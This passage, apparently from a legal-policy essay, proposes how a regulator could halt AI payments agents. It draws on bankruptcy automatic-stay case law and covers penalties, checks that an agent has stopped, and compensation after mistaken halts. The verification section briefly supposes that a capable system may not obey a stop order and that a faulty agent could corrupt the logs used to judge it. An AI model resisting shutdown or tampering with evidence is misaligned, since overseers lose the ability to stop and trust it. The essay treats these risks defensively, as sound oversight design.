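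An operator with a question like this should have to stop first and then ask the regulator. Creditors have been in a similar position since *Kleidman v. Pearlman*, a 2026 appeals ruling about a man who kept suing a bankrupt debtor's wife, arguing that the stay did not protect her. In *Think You're Only Suing the Spouse?*, Zofchak and Groseclose (2026) conclude from the ruling that creditors should not decide for themselves whether the stay applies. Requiring operators to ask is fair only if someone answers quickly, so the regulator would need an official on call.

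### "The computer did it"

Creditors have been breaching the stay by computer for decades, and most courts do not accept the computer as an excuse. In *In re Wedco Manufacturing*, the U.S. Small Business Administration knew that Wedco was bankrupt and had tried to stop collecting from it, but its computer still sent a notice about possible collection by the Treasury. Kenter's *Computers Are People Too* explains that the court held the agency responsible for its computer as it would be for a careless employee. Wedco was a company, so it could not use § 362(k), and the court scheduled another hearing on contempt. Kenter adds that a phone call to the agency might have avoided the dispute.

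A debt collector in *In re Campion* (Klein, 2003) knew that Michael P. Campion was bankrupt but had filed the notice under "Mike P. Campion". Its program matched accounts by last name and the first three letters of the first name, so it did not connect "Mic" with "Mik", and the collector garnished his wages. Campion lost about $250, but his legal fees came to $6,735. Klein wrote that when a program makes an error, "the employer bears the risk of the consequences".

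A failed safeguard is no excuse either. Ward and Smith's *Can actions be inadvertent and intentional simultaneously?* describes a surgical practice that ticked boxes in its records system to stop invoices to a bankrupt patient. The boxes did not stay ticked, and another invoice went out. The court held the practice liable even though an outside company ran the billing. But the practice had fixed the error immediately and offered to settle, so the judge cut the patient's legal fees from $17,500 to just over $2,500.

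A few courts have been more lenient. Small (1995), in *In Re Brock Utilities & Grading, Inc*, describes an earlier case in which a creditor had blocked automatic letters and an untrained employee accidentally removed the block. That court did not consider the next letter willful. Small thought such cases should be judged on their circumstances, and he denied damages in his own case because one call to the tax office would have settled the matter.

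The operator of the payments agent should expect to be held to the stricter view, because it chose to let software act for it. Revoking the agent's keys once is not enough if a routine update restores them, so somebody has to check after each update that the block is still in place. The operator should also be responsible for contractors that run parts of the agent.

Damages alone may not make operators careful, because most people missing $500 would not attend a hearing to recover it. *In re Jennings* (2026, on FindLaw) concerned a landlord whose new software sent a bankrupt tenant two notices to vacate. The judge found a willful breach of the stay but awarded nothing, because the tenant had no transportation to the hearing and so presented no evidence of her losses.

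A fixed penalty for each act avoids this problem. Ward and Smith's *54,000 Reasons Not to Violate the Automatic Stay* describes a mortgage company that called a bankrupt couple three or four times a day for six months. The judge charged it $100 for each of about 540 calls, for a total of $54,000. With legal fees and travel costs, the company owed more than the couple's whole mortgage.

If a payments agent ignored a halt and made 20,000 payments a day, a penalty of $100 a payment would cost its operator $2 million a day. If the operator overlooked the keys at one bank and 5% of the payments continued, the penalty would be $100,000 a day. Both sums are far more than the payments are worth to users, which is $3 each if a day without all 20,000 costs $60,000. A $100 penalty would deter an operator tempted to earn that $3 as long as the chance of detection was above 3%. The penalty should be lower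 for an operator that found and reported its own mistake, and higher for one that made a habit of ignoring halts. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania similarly found punitive damages justified against a business that regularly ignored the stay.

### Checking that the agent has stopped

A bankrupt person usually notices a breach of the stay because a creditor calls or writes, but the supplier who reported the payments agent cannot tell whether the agent is still running for other customers.

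The operator may have several copies of the agent and lose track of some. If the model's weights are public, halting one operator leaves everyone else's copies working. Part of the service may run in a country where the regulator cannot inspect a server or compel its owner to answer. Control is also split among the developer, the cloud company, the operator and the banks, and each could truthfully say that its own part had stopped. A sufficiently capable system may not reliably obey an order to stop.

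The rule should therefore apply to the agent's effects. A regulator can seldom prove that no copy of a model is running anywhere, but it can find out whether this operator's agent is still moving money. Proof that the payments agent has stopped doing so could have three parts.

| Evidence | Who supplies it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation that the agent's keys no longer work, with the time of revocation | Each bank | Accounts at banks nobody asked |
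| Records of attempted and completed payments since 9:00 | The banks and the cloud company | Activity on other companies' servers |
| A sworn list of every copy, account, server and contractor | A named officer of the operator | Anything the officer doesn't know or hides |

The records have to come from outside because a faulty agent may have written the operator's logs, and Perez points out that an agentic system can corrupt the evidence needed to decide whether to stop it. Waiting an hour also helps, because a forgotten copy that handled 1% of the payments would make about eight in that time if they were spread evenly. Seeing none would be good evidence that no such copy was using those banks. The official could also ask each bank to try a one-cent payment with the old keys and confirm that it fails.

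The official can use the sworn statement to work out which banks and companies to ask, though the statement doesn't find anything by itself. The person who must sign it also has a strong reason to look for forgotten copies first.

Notice of the halt should go to the banks, the developer and the cloud company as well as the operator. A company cannot fairly be liable for helping to breach a halt it has never heard of, but once it knows, it should have to stop its own part and say when it did so. If the service runs abroad, domestic banks can still refuse its payments, though other kinds of AI service may have no domestic intermediary that can block them.

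### Three ways to treat a mistaken filer

Suppose the operator obeys, users lose $120,000 while the agent is off for two days, and the reviewer finds nothing wrong with it. The supplier who filed the report was honest. An employee had mistyped the account number on one invoice, and the documents made it look like the agent's error.

If a court dismisses creditors' petition to force a debtor into bankruptcy, and not everyone consented to the dismissal, section 303(i) of the Bankruptcy Code lets it order the creditors to pay the debtor's costs and legal fees, even if they acted honestly. Only creditors who filed in bad faith may have to pay damages for the harm the petition caused, as well as punitive damages.

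The rules for preliminary injunctions are stricter about honest mistakes. Under Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, any applicant except the federal government must provide security, usually a bond, to cover the other side's losses if the injunction proves wrongful. The judge sets the amount, which normally caps what the other side can recover. Four justices in *Doehr*, the case about the claim on a man's house, thought due process required a bond there too.

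At the other extreme, every US state protects people who report suspected child abuse in good faith from being sued over the report. Similarly, under copyright law, the sender of a mistaken takedown notice owes damages only for a knowing misrepresentation. Legislators chose these rules because they worried more about people failing to report harm than about mistaken reports.

None of the three was written with users in mind. Section 303(i) compensates the debtor, and an injunction bond protects the party under the injunction. During a halt of the payments agent, most of the loss falls on businesses that neither filed the report nor operate the agent. If a statute does not mention them, they will bear the $120,000 unless their contracts provide otherwise.

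### Who should pay the $120,000

A supplier missing $500 can gain at most $500 by filing a report. If it is 95% sure that the agent is at fault, its expected liability for a wrongful halt is $6,000, so it will stay quiet. It would have to be about 99.6% sure before filing made financial sense, even though stopping a faulty agent for two days saves other payees $800,000. Requiring a bond would also deter the supplier, because even if a bonding company charged only 2%, the supplier would pay $2,400 to complain about $500.

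Honest filers should therefore owe nothing. A filer who forges a bank record or knowingly reports a sound agent should owe the full $120,000 and the cost of the review. A careless filer, such as a bank that never checks its own monitor, falls between these two. A bank can afford to investigate and buy insurance, so it could reasonably pay for gross carelessness, while a member of the public should be liable only for dishonesty.

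**The operator** knows which payments it failed to make, can include the risk in its prices, and can shorten the halt by keeping good logs. If it has to pay its users, it will also maintain a better fallback. But in this example it did nothing wrong and cannot make an official work faster, and a start-up might not survive a few honest mistakes by other people.

**A public fund** would spread the cost. Suppose the 1,000 reports in the earlier screening example arrive over a year, one for each payments agent in the country. The 95 mistaken two-day halts would cost $11.4 million, or $11,400 per operator if a levy on operators covered the full cost. Stopping the 45 faulty agents for two days would save payees $36 million. But an operator whose users are fully covered has less reason to hurry.

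Splitting the compensation between the operator and the fund would answer most of these objections. The operator can check 200 payments in about two hours, so an official could reasonably decide within six hours of the halt. The operator would pay its users $15,000 for those six hours. The fund would pay the other $105,000, since the regulator would be responsible for most of the delay after that. If the operator held back its logs, it would pay for the extra time. The levy would fall to about $10,000 per operator.

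The fund could pay a flat $3 for each missed payment, estimating the number missed from the previous month's average so that nobody gains by submitting extra invoices during a halt. A flat rate is quick, but it would give a firm that missed its payroll and lost its staff the same $3 as one whose office chairs came late. Businesses with serious losses would therefore need a way to claim more.

Users should get this money only if the reviewer finds the agent sound. If the report was true, the operator should compensate them itself. An operator that quietly repairs a fault during the halt should also compensate its users, because otherwise the fund would pay for halts that worked.

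The fund should also pay before it is settled whether the filer was honest, because that could take months. If the report turns out to be malicious, the fund can recover the money from the filer. Some malicious filers will have no money to recover, and the operators who pay the levy will then bear the loss.
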